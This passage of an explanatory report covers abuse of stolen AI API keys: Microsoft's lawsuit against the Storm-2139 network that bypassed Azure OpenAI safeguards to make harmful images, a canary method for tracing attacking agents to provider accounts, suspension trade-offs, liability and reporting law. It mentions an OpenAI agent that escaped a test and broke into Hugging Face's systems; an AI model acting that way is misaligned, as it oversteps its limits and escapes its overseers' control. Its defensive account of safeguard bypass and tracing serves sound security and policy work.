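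According to Microsoft, the group made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. The group used the stolen keys until at least 17 September 2024, 53 days after the first date in the complaint. It would have continued if Microsoft hadn't cancelled and replaced the customers' keys. Microsoft does not explain why this took until September. It may have been watching the group, or replacing keys while the group found others.

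On 19 December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). It relied on laws against computer intrusion, racketeering, trademark misuse and bypassing copyright protection. Under the last of these, it sought $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, or $500,000 to $6.25 million on each of two claims. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, and the order became public on 10 January 2025. A Microsoft lawyer expected the seizure to provide "crucial evidence" about the people involved, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*.

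The members reacted within days. In channels Microsoft was monitoring, they guessed at who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others wrote to the lawyers to blame one another. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* quotes one message, whose sender described a relay with more than 3,500 users and complained that the people Microsoft was suing didn't "even sell anything". Another email told the lawyers to look for "drago", the alias of a man Microsoft later named. The senders may have been trying to protect themselves or hurt rivals, so their claims are weak evidence, but they gave investigators names to check.

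In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants it accused of developing or supplying the tools: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations, and it dropped its civil claims against the one in Illinois for the same reason. It said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad.

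There has been no public sign of a judgment or an arrest since then. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's legal actions that runs to June 2026, credits the case with seizing the group's domains and cutting off its income. It mentions arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt for other cases, but none for Storm-2139. The trade has continued, as the relays of 2026 show.

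The case still shows that a court order can achieve more than revocation. Replacing the keys stopped their use, while the seizure took away the group's website and led its members to turn on each other. A New York court accepted similar reasoning in May 2026, in a Microsoft case about certificates that made malicious software look trustworthy. Microsoft had revoked more than 200 of the certificates without stopping the defendants, and according to Internet Cases' *Computer Crime*, the court treated this as a reason for a seizure.

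### Tracing an agent to an account

Microsoft could start from the stolen keys because it ran the service. The victim of an attack by an AI agent has less to start from, because the victim sees only the agent's actions. The model's provider can see which account pays for the model but doesn't see the attack. In 2026, an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI, and the link became clear only when the two companies' investigations converged.

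Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to make the connection:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. The authority puts a marker, called a canary, into something the agent will read.
3. The agent sends the text to its model, and the provider logs it with the account's name.
4. The authority gives the provider the canary and a short time window, and the provider searches its logs for a match.

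The simplest canary is an odd string, such as a made-up reference code in a reply to a support message. Six random letters and digits allow about 2.2 billion codes, so a chance match is unlikely. But a careful criminal could remove the code by having software reword everything before the model reads it.

For this case, Chocron and colleagues hide the signal in the meaning of the content. A web page might combine a particular subject, type of page, layout and style. If the criminal's software removes these features, the agent loses information it needs to use the page. Suppose each of the four features has ten equally common versions, giving 10,000 combinations. Among 100,000 sessions in the time window, about ten would match a given combination by chance. If the agent then read a second page with a new combination, the expected number of chance matches would fall to 0.001. Real traffic is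 less evenly spread, so a provider would probably need more pages.

The researchers tested the method on agents that exchange messages, browse websites and carry out cyberattacks. They report near-perfect detection with the simple strings when nobody tried to evade them, and say that the meaning-based canaries remained detectable despite attempts to rewrite them. They also found that a provider could search its logs quickly enough at the scale of a large service.

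The method works only if the agent uses a hosted model and the authority can expose the agent to a canary. It also relies on the provider logging the text, which it doesn't do for customers with zero data retention. A provider that knows the canary in advance might instead check for it as requests arrive.

If an agent uses a stolen key, the trace leads to the key's owner, who is also a victim and may well not know about the theft. The provider should revoke the key and ask the owner about the requests, rather than suspend the account and treat the owner as the attacker. If the agent uses a relay, the trace leads to one of the relay's accounts, and repeating the trace could reveal others.

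### Cutting off the wrong customer

If an honest customer loses access, its product may stop working, and its own customers may leave. The provider can compare this cost with the harm a thief might do. If p is the probability that the alarm is right, cutting access at once makes sense when

p × harm if a thief keeps access > (1 − p) × cost to an honest customer

In the earlier example of a provider with a million keys, about 9% of the alarms were right. The provider should then act on an alarm alone only if unauthorized use would do at least about ten times as much harm as wrongly suspending a customer. That may well be true of a dangerous gated model, but probably isn't of a bakery's chatbot. Wrongly suspending access to a gated model can also do serious harm, though, since an approved security team could be using it to fight off an attack. The best remedy is for the provider and customer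 each to have a phone number that someone answers at any hour, because a suspension that ends after a ten-minute call does much less damage than one that waits for an email queue.

Providers have usually designed their appeals for customers who misuse a model themselves. Microsoft says its staff can review flagged text on Azure OpenAI, and that it emails the customer after confirming abuse. Except in severe or repeated cases, the customer typically gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. That is fair to someone who made a mistake, but if the key was stolen, the thief could keep using it while the provider waits for a reply. If the provider suspends the key immediately but leaves the account open, the owner can still log in and create a new key.

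Relay operators will appeal too, and may claim that someone stole their key. The provider can ask what the key was for and check whether the account has any ordinary use that fits the answer. If the appeal succeeds, the customer should get a new credential, because a thief may still have the old one.

### Who pays the bill

The contract usually makes the customer responsible at first. Microsoft's customer agreement, which the complaint quotes, says the customer controls access to the products and "is responsible for any use" that breaks the agreement. The group's use of the stolen keys drained their owners' balances. The complaint does not say whether Microsoft refunded those customers.

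A provider can forgive charges for unauthorized use, but customers can't count on it. In the United States, federal law limits what a credit card holder owes for unauthorized charges to $50, so card companies bear most of the loss and have a strong reason to catch fraud. No comparable law protects the owner of an API key. A provider that charges in full for stolen usage earns money from it, although it may later lose the customer.

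There are good arguments for and against refunding customers for unauthorized use. The customer usually left the key in an app or in public code, and refunding everyone would give customers less reason to be careful. It would also attract fraud from customers who sell their access and then report a theft. But only the provider can enforce a cap on every request, and a three-person firm can't absorb an $82,000 bill. A refund also costs the provider less than the billed amount, since the price includes its profit. A reasonable division would make the customer liable for charges up to a cap it had chosen, and the provider liable for any charges above that cap or incurred after the customer reports the theft.

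A victim who wants a refund should report quickly and send records that separate the intruder's requests from its own. If the intruder subscribed to a model through a marketplace, as in Fortinet's case, the victim may also have to dispute the charge with the model's seller.

### What the law requires someone to report

Three sets of rules require developers of advanced models to report serious incidents, but a stolen key or a borrowed login will rarely meet their definitions of one.

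California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Unauthorized access counts as a critical safety incident only if it involves the model's weights and leads to death or injury, so using a stolen key doesn't qualify by itself because the key doesn't give access to the weights. The developer might still have to file a report if the model then helped cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts toward this only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight.

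New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 listed unauthorized use of a frontier model as a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. That could have covered the use of a stolen key to reach a dangerous gated model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended definition of a reportable incident appears to exclude such use.

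The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have signed, adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as the theft of its weights. A provider could argue that one customer's stolen key isn't a serious breach, though that would be harder to argue if the key opened a restricted cybersecurity model and the thief used it in an attack.

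None of these rules would clearly have required Anthropic to report the contractors who used Mythos Preview, because the contractors never accessed the model's weights and nobody is known to have been harmed.

The key's owner is more likely to have a duty to report, under ordinary data protection law. If the intruder also read personal data, for example by searching the victim's databases, the GDPR generally gives a company 72 hours to tell its regulator. One theft can create this duty for many companies. Anthropic reports that in one of the ShinyHunters cases, the thieves copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Each organisation would have had to find out for itself what the thieves had opened.

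A law requiring a report for every stolen key would overwhelm the authorities with minor cases. Limiting the requirement to gated models would produce far fewer reports and would warn other developers, since someone who loses access to one company's restricted model may well try another's.
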